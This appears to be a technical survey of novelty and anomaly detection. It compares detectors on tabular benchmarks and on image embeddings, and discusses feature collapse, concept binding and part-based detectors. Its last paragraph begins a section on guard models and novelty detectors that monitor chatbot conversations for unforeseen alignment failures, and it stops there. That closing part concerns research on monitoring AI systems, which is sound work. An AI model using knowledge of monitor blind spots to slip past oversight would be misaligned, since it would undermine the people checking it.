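Predicting each feature from the others needs far fewer tests. With 200 features there are 200 prediction errors, and a detector can keep its false positive rate at 1 percent by flagging an input only when the largest error exceeds about 4.1 times its typical size. At (1.5, −1.5), both features of the pair have errors of 6.5 times the typical size, so the detector would flag the input if its prediction models were accurate. Adding up all 200 squared errors would again make the two large ones harder to detect, so the largest error is the better score when an input breaks only one relation.

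## Which detectors find broken relations between features in tests?

The worked examples in earlier sections show which detectors can find an unfamiliar combination in principle. Researchers have also compared detectors on large collections of tables, and when they break the relations between features on purpose, the results mostly match the examples. With real anomalies, detectors that ignore combinations often do well, so many of those anomalies probably aren't unfamiliar combinations.

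### Removing all the dependence at once

*ADBench*, published in 2022, compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. Fourteen are unsupervised, meaning they learn without labelled anomalies, and the other 16 use some or all of the labels. The study tested the algorithms on the datasets' own anomalies and on four kinds of artificial ones, including dependency anomalies.

To generate the dependency anomalies, they used the method described earlier, drawing each feature independently from its own distribution. They modelled the dependence between features with a vine copula, which combines models of pairs of features. They discarded the datasets' real anomalies because their types were unknown.

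The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour ranked first of the 14 unsupervised detectors on these anomalies, and LOF ranked second. Both use all the features together. HBOS, ECOD and COPOD score each feature separately, so in theory they can do little better than chance.

Surprisingly, most of the algorithms that used labelled examples of dependency anomalies did worse than nearest-neighbour distance, which used no labels. *ADBench* suggests that a partial set of labels doesn't capture all the characteristics of an anomaly type. That is plausible for broken relations, because a relation can break in many ways and examples of some are little help in detecting the others. The main exception was XGBOD, which gives a classifier the scores of several unsupervised detectors. With enough labels, it matched or beat the best unsupervised detector.

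These dependency anomalies are easier to find than most unfamiliar combinations because they break every relation between features at once. In the earlier example, 200 features form 100 pairs, each with a correlation of 0.9. If we draw all 200 values independently, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1,050, far above the cutoff of 249, and a detector that uses the true mean and covariance would flag almost every such input. If we draw only one pair independently and leave the other 99 intact, the expected distance is about 209, and the detector flags the input only about 6 percent of the time. A good result on *ADBench*'s dependency anomalies therefore doesn't mean that a detector would flag one mismatched pair in a wide table.

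### Breaking some of the relations

*MacrOData* includes SynBench, a set of 800 artificial tables with up to 100 features and five kinds of anomaly. Two of these kinds break relations between features. One inverts or permutes roughly a third to two-thirds of the features, and the other cuts or reverses links in a causal model.

Ding and colleagues tested detectors on both kinds. The table sets their average AUROCs for inverted or permuted features, most of which appeared earlier, beside those for broken causal links:

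| Detector | Inverted or permuted features | Broken causal links |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.849 | 0.980 |
| Isolation forest | 0.677 | 0.964 |
| Network trained on Gaussian mixtures | 0.862 | 0.979 |
| Network trained on inverted or permuted features | 0.994 | 0.759 |
| Network trained on broken causal links | 0.785 | 0.981 |

The networks trained on one way of breaking relations between features did much worse when tested on the other. Nearest-neighbour distance beat them in both of these tests. A specialised detector is therefore risky when nobody knows what form an unfamiliar combination will take.

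The isolation forest's score of 0.964 is suspiciously high for a method that does poorly on inverted features. Breaking a causal link can change the values of all the features further along the chain. Many of these anomalies may therefore contain an extreme value as well as a broken relation, which would make them easy to isolate.

*MacrOData* ranks 14 detectors on SynBench. It includes OutFormer, FoMo-0D and TabPFN-OD, the version of TabPFN that averages its prediction errors over the features. It also includes EGMM, an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures. EGMM fits mixtures to several random resamples of the data, discards those that fit worst, and averages the log-likelihoods from the rest. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were:

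| Kind of anomaly | TabPFN-OD | EGMM | OutFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted or permuted features | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Broken causal links | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Larger variance in some features of a Gaussian mixture | 8.4 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

TabPFN-OD did best on both kinds of broken relation, as expected from a method that tests those relations directly. *MacrOData* attributes TabPFN-OD's success partly to pretraining on tables with many forms of dependence. OutFormer had a similar advantage because it trained on tables from the same types of generator, but EGMM matched it on inverted features and clearly beat it on broken causal links.

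TabPFN-OD may rank poorly in the last row because it relies on a single predicted value for each feature. That value can fall in the empty space between clusters, as in the earlier example of (5, 5). EGMM doesn't have this problem, and it was the only one of the three to rank in the top five on average for all three kinds of anomaly.

### Real anomalies are often visible in single features

*ADBench* found no unsupervised detector that was significantly better than all the others on the real anomalies in its 57 datasets. ECOD, COPOD and HBOS don't consider combinations of feature values, but at least one of them had the best or joint-best score on 16 of the datasets, according to the paper's appendix. ECOD also had a higher AUROC than nearest-neighbour distance on 33 of the 57.

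The difference between datasets can be very large:

| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | LOF | ECOD | COPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Letter | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Pendigits | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Shuttle | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the Vowels and Letter datasets, checking each feature separately for extreme values is almost useless for finding anomalies, but distances over all the features separate anomalies well from normal records. These datasets are therefore good candidates for containing unfamiliar combinations. In Shuttle, extreme values are enough to identify nearly all the anomalies.

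Neighbour distance did better than ECOD on 8 of the 10 datasets that *ADBench* made by running images or text through a pretrained network, though often by only a few points.

Contaminated training data may account for some of ECOD's success. *ADBench* put 70 percent of each dataset in the training set, including the same share of its anomalies, so a test anomaly could have near-copies among the reference points. On the network traffic dataset http, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly all the anomalies as more familiar than the normal records. Repeated records are a likely cause. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023) removed 345,598 duplicates from their version of this dataset in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*.

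*ADBench* tested the effect of repetition by including each anomaly up to six times in both the training and test data. With six copies, the median AUROC of the unsupervised detectors fell by 16.43 percent, equivalent to a drop from 0.80 to 0.67. Repetition barely affected algorithms that used labels.

The researchers also added irrelevant features, up to half of the total number. This reduced the AUROC of unsupervised detectors by up to about 10 percent. Even the worst fully supervised algorithm lost no more than 5 percent, because supervised algorithms can learn from labels which features to ignore. These tests used the datasets' own anomalies, and the loss may well be greater for an input that breaks only one relation.

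Labels were also much more useful for real anomalies than for dependency anomalies. With only 1 percent of the real anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised algorithms beat the best unsupervised detector. This is probably because many of these datasets treat one class, such as a disease or a type of attack, as the anomaly, so a few labelled examples resemble the other anomalies. Nobody can provide such examples for an unforeseen combination.

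### Two groups of datasets

Bouman and colleagues compared 32 unsupervised algorithms on 52 tables of numerical data. They removed duplicate records, rescaled every feature, and averaged each algorithm's results over a range of reasonable settings, because a user without labels cannot tell which settings are best. The algorithms scored all the records in a table without a separate training set, so this was again a test of outlier detection rather than novelty detection.

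The extended isolation forest had the highest average AUROC, 0.773, followed by the distance to the k-th neighbour with 0.769. LOF managed only 0.630. This average hides a clear division, which appeared when the researchers grouped the datasets by which algorithms did well on them. LOF and similar methods did well on 12 datasets, which they called "local". On the rest, called "global", a different set of algorithms did best. The table gives ranks out of 32, according to average AUROC:

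| Detector | Local datasets | Global datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest neighbours | 1 | 14 |
| LOF | 5 | 27 |
| Gaussian mixture | 8 | 23 |
| Robust Mahalanobis distance (MCD) | 10 | 10 |
| Extended isolation forest | 15 | 1 |
| HBOS | 19 | 13 |
| COPOD | 26 | 3 |
| ECOD | 30 | 9 |

COPOD ranked third on the global datasets, which suggests that many anomalies in those datasets have extreme values in single features. On the local datasets, which include Vowels and Letter, neighbour distance ranked first, and COPOD and ECOD ranked near the bottom. The ranking on the local datasets is therefore probably a better guide than the overall average for finding unfamiliar combinations.

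The evidence is partly circular, because the researchers formed the groups from the algorithms' results and then compared the algorithms within each group. Their one independent check was a handwriting dataset that earlier researchers had built in two versions, one with local anomalies and one with global anomalies. Each version fell into the expected group. But a local anomaly is a point in a region less dense than its surroundings, which isn't quite the same as an unfamiliar combination. Bouman and colleagues say that very little is known about which types of anomaly the usual test datasets contain.

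In some of these datasets, the anomalies are also just a class that someone chose, which may be neither rare nor unusual. In a dataset on Parkinson's disease, 147 of the 195 records count as anomalies. In two others, the "normal" records were more varied than the anomalies, which made most detectors do worse than guessing, so the researchers swapped the labels.

CBLOF was the best unsupervised detector on average in *ADBench* but the worst in the later study, probably because the two studies used different versions. The later study's average AUROC of 0.519 is for the original version, which weights scores by cluster size. Without the weighting, the average was 0.741. *ADBench* took most of its unsupervised detectors from PyOD, where the unweighted version is the default.

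### Hundreds of real tables

*MacrOData* criticises *ADBench* for having only about 50 datasets, a collection small enough for a few unusual ones to change the ranking of detectors. It adds that nearly half of the datasets, excluding the image and text ones, have fewer than 20 features and that some are near-duplicates. It also argues that most of *ADBench*'s anomalies stand out across many features at once, like points with added random noise. The paper infers this indirectly, from the assumptions of the detectors that did well.

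The researchers built a larger collection from TabLib, which holds 627 million tables from GitHub and the web. They kept tables with at least 1,000 rows and three numerical features, then used half of these to build OddBench and the other half to build OvRBench.

OddBench consists of tables in which one category has a name such as "fraud", "failure" or "defect", and it treats the rows in that category as anomalies. Tables were kept only if an ordinary classifier with access to the labels could separate the anomalies from the other rows with an AUROC of at least 0.6. This left 2,907 candidates, which were inspected by hand. About 1,300 really concerned anomalies, and 790 remained after duplicates were removed. Of these, 690 were published in full, and the test labels of the other 100 were withheld for a public ranking of detectors.

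OvRBench is built from tables whose rows are divided into classes, including 201 tables from existing collections. The largest class counts as normal, and a sample of the other classes serves as the anomalies, which make up between 5 and 20 percent of the data. The benchmark has 856 datasets, of which 756 are public.

The training data in both collections contain only normal rows, so these are tests of novelty detection. *MacrOData* averages the results of classical detectors over several settings. The table gives the average rank among 14 detectors and a relative score, which is 1 for the best detector on a dataset and 0 for the worst. Both are based on the area under the precision-recall curve:

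| Detector | OddBench rank | OddBench score | OvRBench rank | OvRBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 5.4 | 0.739 | 5.9 | 0.821 |
| EGMM | 5.8 | 0.724 | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Average squared neighbour distance | 5.9 | 0.710 | 5.9 | 0.816 |
| TabPFN-OD | 6.1 | 0.716 | 6.2 | 0.815 |
| FoMo-0D | 6.5 | 0.721 | 7.2 | 0.783 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 6.8 | 0.684 | 6.5 | 0.805 |
| LOF | 6.9 | 0.676 | 7.0 | 0.775 |
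| Isolation forest | 8.4 | 0.589 | 8.0 | 0.744 |

OutFormer was significantly better than every other detector on OddBench by this measure. On OvRBench, EGMM had a slightly better rank and score than OutFormer, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.255). EGMM, a classical method, therefore performs about as well as the pretrained models when the anomalies are members of other classes. Its main disadvantage is that it is slow, because it has to fit many mixtures for each dataset.

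No detector consistently outperforms the rest. Even the best average ranks are above 5, while random ranks would average 7.5. The results also depend on the measure used. By AUROC, OutFormer was statistically indistinguishable on OddBench from the average squared neighbour distance, one of the oldest methods in the field.

The same is true of the older collection, *ADBench*. Ding and colleagues tested OutFormer on its datasets with only normal rows in the training data. OutFormer had the best average rank of 12 detectors, 4.0, compared with 4.7 for TabPFN-OD, 5.1 for the distance to the k-th neighbour and 6.0 for FoMo-0D. They describe its lead as significant, but their tests give p-values of 0.12 against TabPFN-OD and 0.06 against neighbour distance, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

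The number of features also affects the choice between the pretrained models. On OddBench tables with more than 100 features, TabPFN-OD had an average rank of 5.3 and OutFormer 6.8. On smaller tables, OutFormer was slightly ahead. *MacrOData* attributes TabPFN-OD's lead on the wider tables to TabPFN's pretraining on larger tables. OutFormer may also be at a disadvantage there because each of its random selections holds at most 100 features.

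The relative scores don't show how many anomalies a detector finds. *MacrOData* concludes that OvRBench is easier because almost every detector scored higher on it, but a relative score also rises if the worst detector scores further below the others. A random forest trained on labelled anomalies consistently beat OutFormer on both collections, which is a clearer sign of how much the detectors miss. The features often contain enough information to identify the anomalies, but a detector can't learn from normal data alone which differences matter.

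### Testing for a single broken relation

OddBench and OvRBench are much larger than earlier collections, but they don't separate unfamiliar combinations from extreme values either. An anomaly labelled "fraud" might be an enormous payment, or one of ordinary size, at an ordinary hour, that the customer would never make. The researchers searched for words including "extreme" and "rare". They also dropped the remaining categorical features from OddBench, so it can't contain a case like the pregnant male dog, which is an unfamiliar combination of categories.

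A user can distinguish unfamiliar combinations from extreme single values in any labelled dataset by first removing the anomalies that a range check or ECOD finds. If neighbour distance, EGMM or a prediction-based detector can identify many of the remaining anomalies, these are probably unfamiliar combinations.

Without labelled anomalies, a user can test a detector by breaking one relation at a time in held-out familiar data. For example, swapping the heights of two randomly chosen people leaves the distribution of heights unchanged but breaks the relation between height and weight in both records. Some altered records will still be ordinary, as with other artificial breaks. Repeating the test for each feature shows which broken relations the detector can detect, and running it on the unaltered records at the same threshold gives its false positive rate.

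## What happens when the features are learned by a neural network?

The tests in the last section used tables whose features people had chosen, but an image has no such list of features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and moving the camera slightly changes most of them without changing what the photograph shows. Each pixel value is common by itself, but almost every new photograph combines them in a way that has never occurred before. A detector that flagged unfamiliar combinations of pixel values would therefore flag nearly every new photograph, which would make its flags useless.

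Detectors for images therefore usually work on embeddings. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers just before its final layer, which computes a score for each class. Photographs of similar things tend to get similar numbers. The covariance matrix also becomes manageable, with 2.1 million separate entries instead of 11 billion.

### Scores on embeddings

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual Mahalanobis detector for images. It is the clustering detector with a shared covariance matrix, except that class labels define the clusters. Its score is the squared distance from a new image's embedding to the nearest class mean. A nearest-neighbour detector works as it does on tables, with the embeddings of the training images as its reference points.

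*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) measures novelty using diversity instead of distance. The Vendi Score of a set of N embeddings is 1 if they are all identical and N if no two are at all similar. The Vendi Novelty Score (VNS) measures how much adding a new image to a class would raise that class's Vendi Score. It sums these increases over the most probable classes, giving more weight to classes to which the classifier assigns a higher probability.

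The table compares VNS with a nearest-neighbour detector and RMDS++, a refined Mahalanobis detector that scales all embeddings to the same length and accounts for their distance from the data as a whole. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that each detector misses at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Papers on image detectors often call this share "FPR95", because they count familiar images as the positives.

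| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, ImageNet | Missed, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.791 | 53% |
| RMDS++ | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.868 | 45% |
| VNS | 0.931 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 39% |

VNS is also fast. With ResNet-50 it took 0.8 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the classifier, compared with 65 for RMDS++. It did as well with 1 percent of the training images as with all of them. But the Mahalanobis detector beat VNS on one of the three ImageNet classifiers when Pasarkar and Dieng gave it the same weighting by class probability.

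The unfamiliar images in these tests came from other datasets, so the results don't show whether VNS detects unfamiliar combinations of familiar features. Its design suggests it may do this poorly. To save time, VNS keeps only the main direction of each class's embeddings and measures how closely a new embedding lines up with it. Two embeddings at the same angle to that direction get the same class score, even if one follows the usual relations between coordinates and the other breaks them.

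But correcting for those relations doesn't always help on embeddings. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian mixture behind the Mahalanobis detector, with one cluster per ImageNet class, and gradually replaced its covariance matrices with one that ignores correlation. Detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved, even though the mixture fitted the familiar ones less and less well. The coordinates of an embedding are learned in training, and a tight relation between two of them may have nothing to do with whether an image is unusual.

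### Distinctions that training removes

A more serious problem is that the network may give two different images the same embedding. Every detector that uses only the embedding must then give them the same score.

If a label depends only on the sum of the earlier pair of standardised features, which have a correlation of 0.9, a network can predict it perfectly with an embedding of one number, x + y. The unfamiliar combination (1.5, −1.5) then gets the embedding 0, which is the mean of the familiar data, so its squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 45 to 0. The squared distance of the ordinary point (1.5, 1.5) stays at 2.4.

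In practice, the network may keep a small trace of the difference between the features. Suppose its embedding has a second coordinate equal to 0.01 × (x − y). This coordinate would barely affect a nearest-neighbour detector, because (1.5, −1.5) lies only 0.03 from the mean on it, while the other coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1.9. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it would recover the full score of 45. But software often adds a small constant to each variance so that the covariance matrix can be inverted reliably, and a constant of 0.001 is enough to reduce the score to 0.9.

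*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term "feature collapse" for the general problem, in which the network gives some unfamiliar inputs the same embeddings as familiar ones. It also gives a way to rule this out in a test. Inputs with the same embedding have the same density, so if the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, no collapse has occurred. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, because two different embeddings can have equal densities.

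Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied how training changes what an embedding contains. They made images in which they could set an object's shape, texture and colour independently, and trained networks to classify one of these properties. They then trained a linear classifier to read each property from the network's internal values. Compared with an untrained network, the property the network had learned to classify was easier to read and the others were harder, although the linear classifier still read them better than chance.

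Their next experiment is closer to the problem of unfamiliar combinations. They made two properties predict the label equally well, for example by always giving each shape its own colour. The networks mostly represented one of the two properties. They represented colour more than shape, and shape more than texture. In some layers, shape was even harder to decode after training than before.

A combination of feature values can be unfamiliar only if the features depend on each other, and strong dependence makes one of the features redundant. If every triangle in the training data is red and every circle is blue, a network can learn to tell triangles from circles by colour alone. A blue triangle, which a detector should flag, may then get almost the same embedding as a blue circle.

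Li and colleagues give a simple example of lost distinctions. They trained a network on the photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could flag dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning any of the details that distinguish cats from dogs, and its embeddings of the two animals overlapped heavily.

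Li and colleagues also estimated how much information remains in the embeddings of four networks trained on ImageNet. For each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings labelled familiar or unfamiliar. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because it wouldn't have labelled examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. On the harder sets, even this classifier couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues treat its error as the lowest that any detector using the embeddings could achieve. This is a slight overstatement, because a non-linear classifier might separate the groups better.

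A second obstacle was that irrelevant directions hid the useful information. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose how many principal components to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Irrelevant features cause the same problem in wide tables, except that here nobody can name the features. Both obstacles shrank only slowly as networks got larger.

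### Choosing another network

Embeddings from a network trained for a different purpose may retain information that a network trained on the task discards. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers trained on narrow collections, such as medical or satellite images. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that a network which keeps only the information it needs to predict the labels will discard whatever identifies the collection as a whole. If every training image is a medical scan, for example, that fact doesn't help the network tell one diagnosis from another.

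At a false positive rate of 5 percent, detectors based on networks trained on medical images missed 53 percent of handwritten digits, even though digits look nothing like medical images. A nearest-neighbour detector on the embeddings of DINOv2, a general image network trained without class labels, missed only 0.9 percent of images from outside the narrow collection. However, it missed 79.7 percent of unknown classes from within the collection, because its embeddings didn't separate those classes well. The researchers therefore use DINOv2 to check the kind of image and the trained classifier to check the class.

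Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly in a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*. In six of eight narrow collections, the variation in the embeddings filled only about as many dimensions as there were classes. Training DINOv2 further on a narrow collection caused the same loss. They reduced the loss by training the classifier to reproduce the parts of DINOv2's embedding that don't distinguish the classes. With ResNet-50, this cut a nearest-neighbour detector's miss rate on images from other domains by about 13 percentage points.

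These experiments concern whole kinds of image, but the same mechanism could affect combinations of feature values. If every cup in the training data has its handle on the outside, the handle's position doesn't help to predict any label, so the embedding could omit it without causing any training errors.

### Which property belongs to which object?

A general network can still obscure a combination if it represents an image as a sum of its contents. CLIP is a widely used network that learned to give photographs and their captions similar embeddings. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, and that each object's vector is roughly the sum of one vector per property.

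If both sums were exact, a red cube beside a blue sphere would have the embedding

red + cube + blue + sphere

and so would a blue cube beside a red sphere. A detector could never flag one of these scenes and accept the other.

The sums are only approximate, explaining 75 to 78 percent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on three sets of computer-generated images when the average vectors of the two objects were added. A classifier trained on the embeddings can also recover which colour belongs to which shape, so the information is present, but the researchers describe its form as complex and specific to each combination. The classifier learns how to find this information from labelled examples, which a novelty detector doesn't have. If the difference between the two scenes is small compared with ordinary variation, the detector's score may not reflect it.

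Comparing images with text is even harder. When a scene contains a cube and something red, CLIP often fails to determine whether the caption "red cube" is correct. Many detectors compare an image's embedding with the names of the known classes, so they may have the same weakness.

Uselis and colleagues show that the limitation isn't inherent in embeddings. Small networks trained from scratch on enough different combinations learned to represent objects correctly even in combinations missing from their training data. These networks combined properties by multiplication as well as addition. Multiplication helps distinguish pairs of objects that have the same properties in different combinations. For example, if red and cube have the value 1, and blue and sphere have the value −1, the products for a red cube and a blue sphere add up to 2, while those for a blue cube and a red sphere add up to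 −2.

Networks also differ in how well they represent the arrangement of an object's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on images that rearrange the same pieces into different objects. ImageNet accuracy did not fully explain which networks were sensitive to the arrangement, so the most accurate classifier may not produce a good embedding for finding unusual arrangements.

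*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test with four views of a room. Three show the same room and one shows an edited version, for example with two objects swapped. Some of the unchanged views look different because of the angle or an obstruction, and a detector that picked the view least like the others could easily choose one of these. In a trial with 100 questions, vision-language models, which answer questions about images, wrongly chose these views far more often than the other unchanged views.

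The images contain enough evidence to identify the swapped objects, since people found them 97 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra Pro, a vision-language model that can compare the views step by step, found them 92 percent of the time. When the edit rotated an object, the model's accuracy fell to 7 percent, compared with 76 percent for people.

### Whole images and separate patches

Many image networks divide a photograph into small square patches, often 196 of them, and compute an embedding for each. Averaging these embeddings into one dilutes local details. If a cup's handle covers 10 patches, it contributes about 5 percent of the average. If each embedding depended only on its patch's content, moving the handle wouldn't change the average. In real networks, each embedding also depends on the patch's position and surroundings, so the move usually changes the average slightly.

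Scoring each patch separately preserves the details but ignores how they fit together. A cup with its handle on the inside still consists of ordinary handle patches and ordinary cup patches, so adding up their scores can miss the unusual combination, as HBOS can on tabular data. Individual patch scores are also noisy, so a bit of unusual background can raise a false alarm.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector called CoOD that works between these two levels. It divides an object into parts, such as the rim, body, handle and base of a cup. One score checks whether each part looks right, and another checks whether the parts are in the right places. CoOD uses CLIP without further training. It finds and encodes the parts as follows:

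1. A language model lists the main visible parts of each known class, usually four to six.
2. CoOD locates the object in the image and enlarges it. It then makes a mask for each part, with the parts and the background competing for each pixel.
3. For each part, it blurs the rest of the image and runs the result through CLIP. An extra input, the average of that part's patches, helps CLIP focus on the part.

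The component shift score then multiplies the probability of the class by the average probability that each masked region shows the expected part:

CSS = P(class) × average of P(part)

CoOD computes this score for every class and keeps the highest. Suppose CLIP gives the class "cup" a probability of 0.9 and each of its four parts a probability of 0.9. The score is 0.81. If the handle looks wrong and its probability drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.63. A normal handle in the wrong place can still have a probability of 0.9, so this score may miss an unfamiliar arrangement.

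The compositional consistency score is designed to detect it. CoOD keeps 1 percent of the training images as references, chosen to be as varied as possible. It selects the four patches in the new image that best represent each part, then pairs them with patches in a reference image of the same class to maximize the total similarity of the pairs. Handle patches should therefore be paired with handle patches, wherever they are in the images.

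CoOD then looks for a single transformation that moves all the selected patches onto their partners. The transformation may shift, rotate, stretch or slant the whole layout, to allow for a different viewpoint. CoOD uses the reference image that leaves the smallest average distance between partners, and computes

CCS = average of (similarity of the pair × e^(−distance²))

A perfectly aligned pair counts in full, and a pair that remains one unit apart counts for 37 percent. If the handle is inside the cup, no single transformation can align the handle, rim, body and base together. The 16 pairs give 32 coordinates to match with only six adjustable numbers, so a misplaced part should leave a clear error. However, an upside-down cup would pass, because rotating the whole layout aligns every part.

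The final score is CSS + α × CCS, and a low value marks an image as unfamiliar. The weight α is 0.5 for general photographs and 0.2 for similar-looking classes such as bird species, whose parts have much the same layout.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements

Liu and colleagues made two tests for unusual arrangements. For one, they used an image generator to make counterfactuals, pictures of a known object with one part in an impossible position. The prompts began "A surreal industrial design prototype of a" and named the object, the part and its position. To make the familiar images, they used the same prompt and random seed but asked for a normal position. They removed counterfactuals in which the part itself had changed too much.

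The other test used real photographs from ImageNet. They grouped classes that share similar parts, such as unicycles, tricycles, mountain bikes and tandems. Each class in a group took a turn as the familiar one, with the others as unfamiliar. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 5 percent:

| Detector | AUROC, counterfactuals | Recall, counterfactuals | AUROC, ImageNet groups | Recall, ImageNet groups |
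|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOD | 0.942 | 54% | 0.754 | 33% |
| CoOD-F, a faster version | 0.811 | 42% | 0.646 | 17% |
| ViM | 0.763 | 45% | 0.556 | 11% |
| Dual | 0.575 | 7% | 0.700 | 21% |
| MCM | 0.545 | 5% | 0.688 | 22% |

MCM compares the whole image with the class names, and Dual adds a comparison with familiar images. ViM combines class scores with the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of the familiar data. Of the existing detectors, ViM had the highest AUROC on the counterfactuals, and Dual had the highest on the ImageNet groups. Eleven of the existing detectors had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 on the counterfactuals, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

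CoOD's lead at this threshold is much smaller than its AUROC suggests. It still missed 46.4 percent of the counterfactuals, compared with 55.4 percent for ViM. Most of the published miss rates are multiples of 1/112, so the test may contain only about 112 counterfactuals, in which case CoOD caught ten more than ViM. CoOD's advantage would be clearer at a looser threshold. Its AUROC of 0.942 implies that it would catch more than three-quarters of the counterfactuals if the user accepted flagging 20 percent of familiar images.

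On the ImageNet groups, CoOD missed 66.7 percent. Some of these misses may be due to the test, since one group consists of the classes "cup" and "coffee mug", which even a person would struggle to tell apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs in a group also differ in ways unrelated to arrangement, which is why they made the counterfactuals.

Success on artificial counterfactuals is good evidence that a detector responds to a controlled change. Both sets of images came from the same generator, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising generated images. But asking the generator to put a part in an impossible position may also cause blurred joints, odd shadows or other flaws. CoOD-F compares the whole-image embedding with the names of the parts and never checks their layout, yet it had a higher AUROC than every existing detector. Either that embedding retains some information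 about the layout, or the counterfactuals differ from the familiar images in other ways too.

The counterfactuals also represent only one kind of unfamiliar combination, in which a rule is broken so badly that anyone looking at the picture would notice. A valid but rare design, or a part that is slightly out of place, would be harder to detect. The test also doesn't show how often a deployed system would encounter any of these combinations.

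CoOD's better-known results mostly concern new classes. In a test on bird species, checking a single part raised the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.958, and using four parts raised it only slightly further, to 0.966, so most of the gain came from looking closely at one part rather than from comparing how several were arranged.

CoOD also has difficulty with unusual viewpoints, because it has to accept a familiar object seen from an odd angle. With ordinary photographs of 104 familiar classes, it missed 10 percent of images from other datasets. The miss rate rose to 24 percent when the familiar photographs showed objects from unusual viewpoints or in cluttered scenes.

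The full method processed 1.5 images per second on a fast graphics card, compared with 89 for MCM and 85 for CoOD-F. At those speeds, checking 10,000 images would take almost two hours instead of about two minutes. Running a fast detector on every image and CoOD only on the doubtful ones would save time, but a fast detector that can't recognise unusual arrangements wouldn't select the right images for CoOD to check.

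### Objects that rarely appear together

An image can also combine whole objects in an unfamiliar way. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a dog and a shark in the sea. An ordinary classifier trained to recognise dogs but not sharks responded mainly to the dog and identified it with 53 percent confidence. The paper's detector, OCO, examines several regions of the image separately, which reduced the confidence to 21 percent.

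OCO divides the network's internal values into six "slots", each of which should represent one object or part of the scene. It assigns a known class to each slot and counts the results, such as four slots for "dog" and two for "cat". During training, it records every pattern that contains more than one class. It then places each new image in one of three groups and gives it a familiarity score:

| Pattern in the new image | Familiarity score |
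|---|---|
| All slots have the same class | Confidence for the whole image × highest slot confidence |
| Several classes, pattern seen in training | Average of p + q − pq over the other classes |
| Several classes, pattern not seen in training | Highest slot confidence |

Here p is the confidence for the main class and q the confidence for another class in the image. The expression p + q − pq is a simplified form of the paper's formula. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the image scores 0.8 when the pattern is known and 0.6 when it is new.

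The difference almost disappears when the network recognises both objects clearly. If p and q are both 0.95, a known pattern scores 0.998 and a new one 0.95. OCO would therefore tend to accept two familiar objects in an unfamiliar combination, as long as the network recognised at least one of them with high confidence. A new pattern mainly helps OCO detect images that the network already classifies with low confidence.

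Treating every new pattern as a warning would instead cause false alarms. With 200 classes and six slots, there are about 96 billion possible patterns, so most are missing from the training data by chance. The slots also don't always correspond to real objects. In one familiar photograph of a dog, OCO labelled parts of the background "slug" and "stick insect". In a test with 200 ImageNet classes, 55 percent of familiar images had a multi-class pattern from the training data. Among photographs of wild plants and animals from another dataset, 68 percent had a new pattern.

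On five sets of unfamiliar images, OCO had an average AUROC of 0.860 with one network and 0.878 with DINOv2, compared with 0.839 and 0.870 for the best existing detectors. To measure how much the co-occurrence patterns contributed, Dai and colleagues removed the pattern-based scores but kept the slots. In the test with 200 classes, the AUROC fell only from 0.937 to 0.928. The unfamiliar images in all these tests showed new classes or textures, not new pairings of known objects, so even this small gain isn't direct evidence that OCO can detect such pairings.

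## Can novelty detection catch unforeseen failures of language models?

Developers often check a chatbot's conversations with a second model, called a guard model. It is a classifier trained on examples of safe and unsafe conversations, so it may miss a failure unlike any of them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding a novelty detector helps. The classifier estimates how unsafe a conversation looks, while the detector measures how much it differs from the training data, whether or not it looks unsafe.

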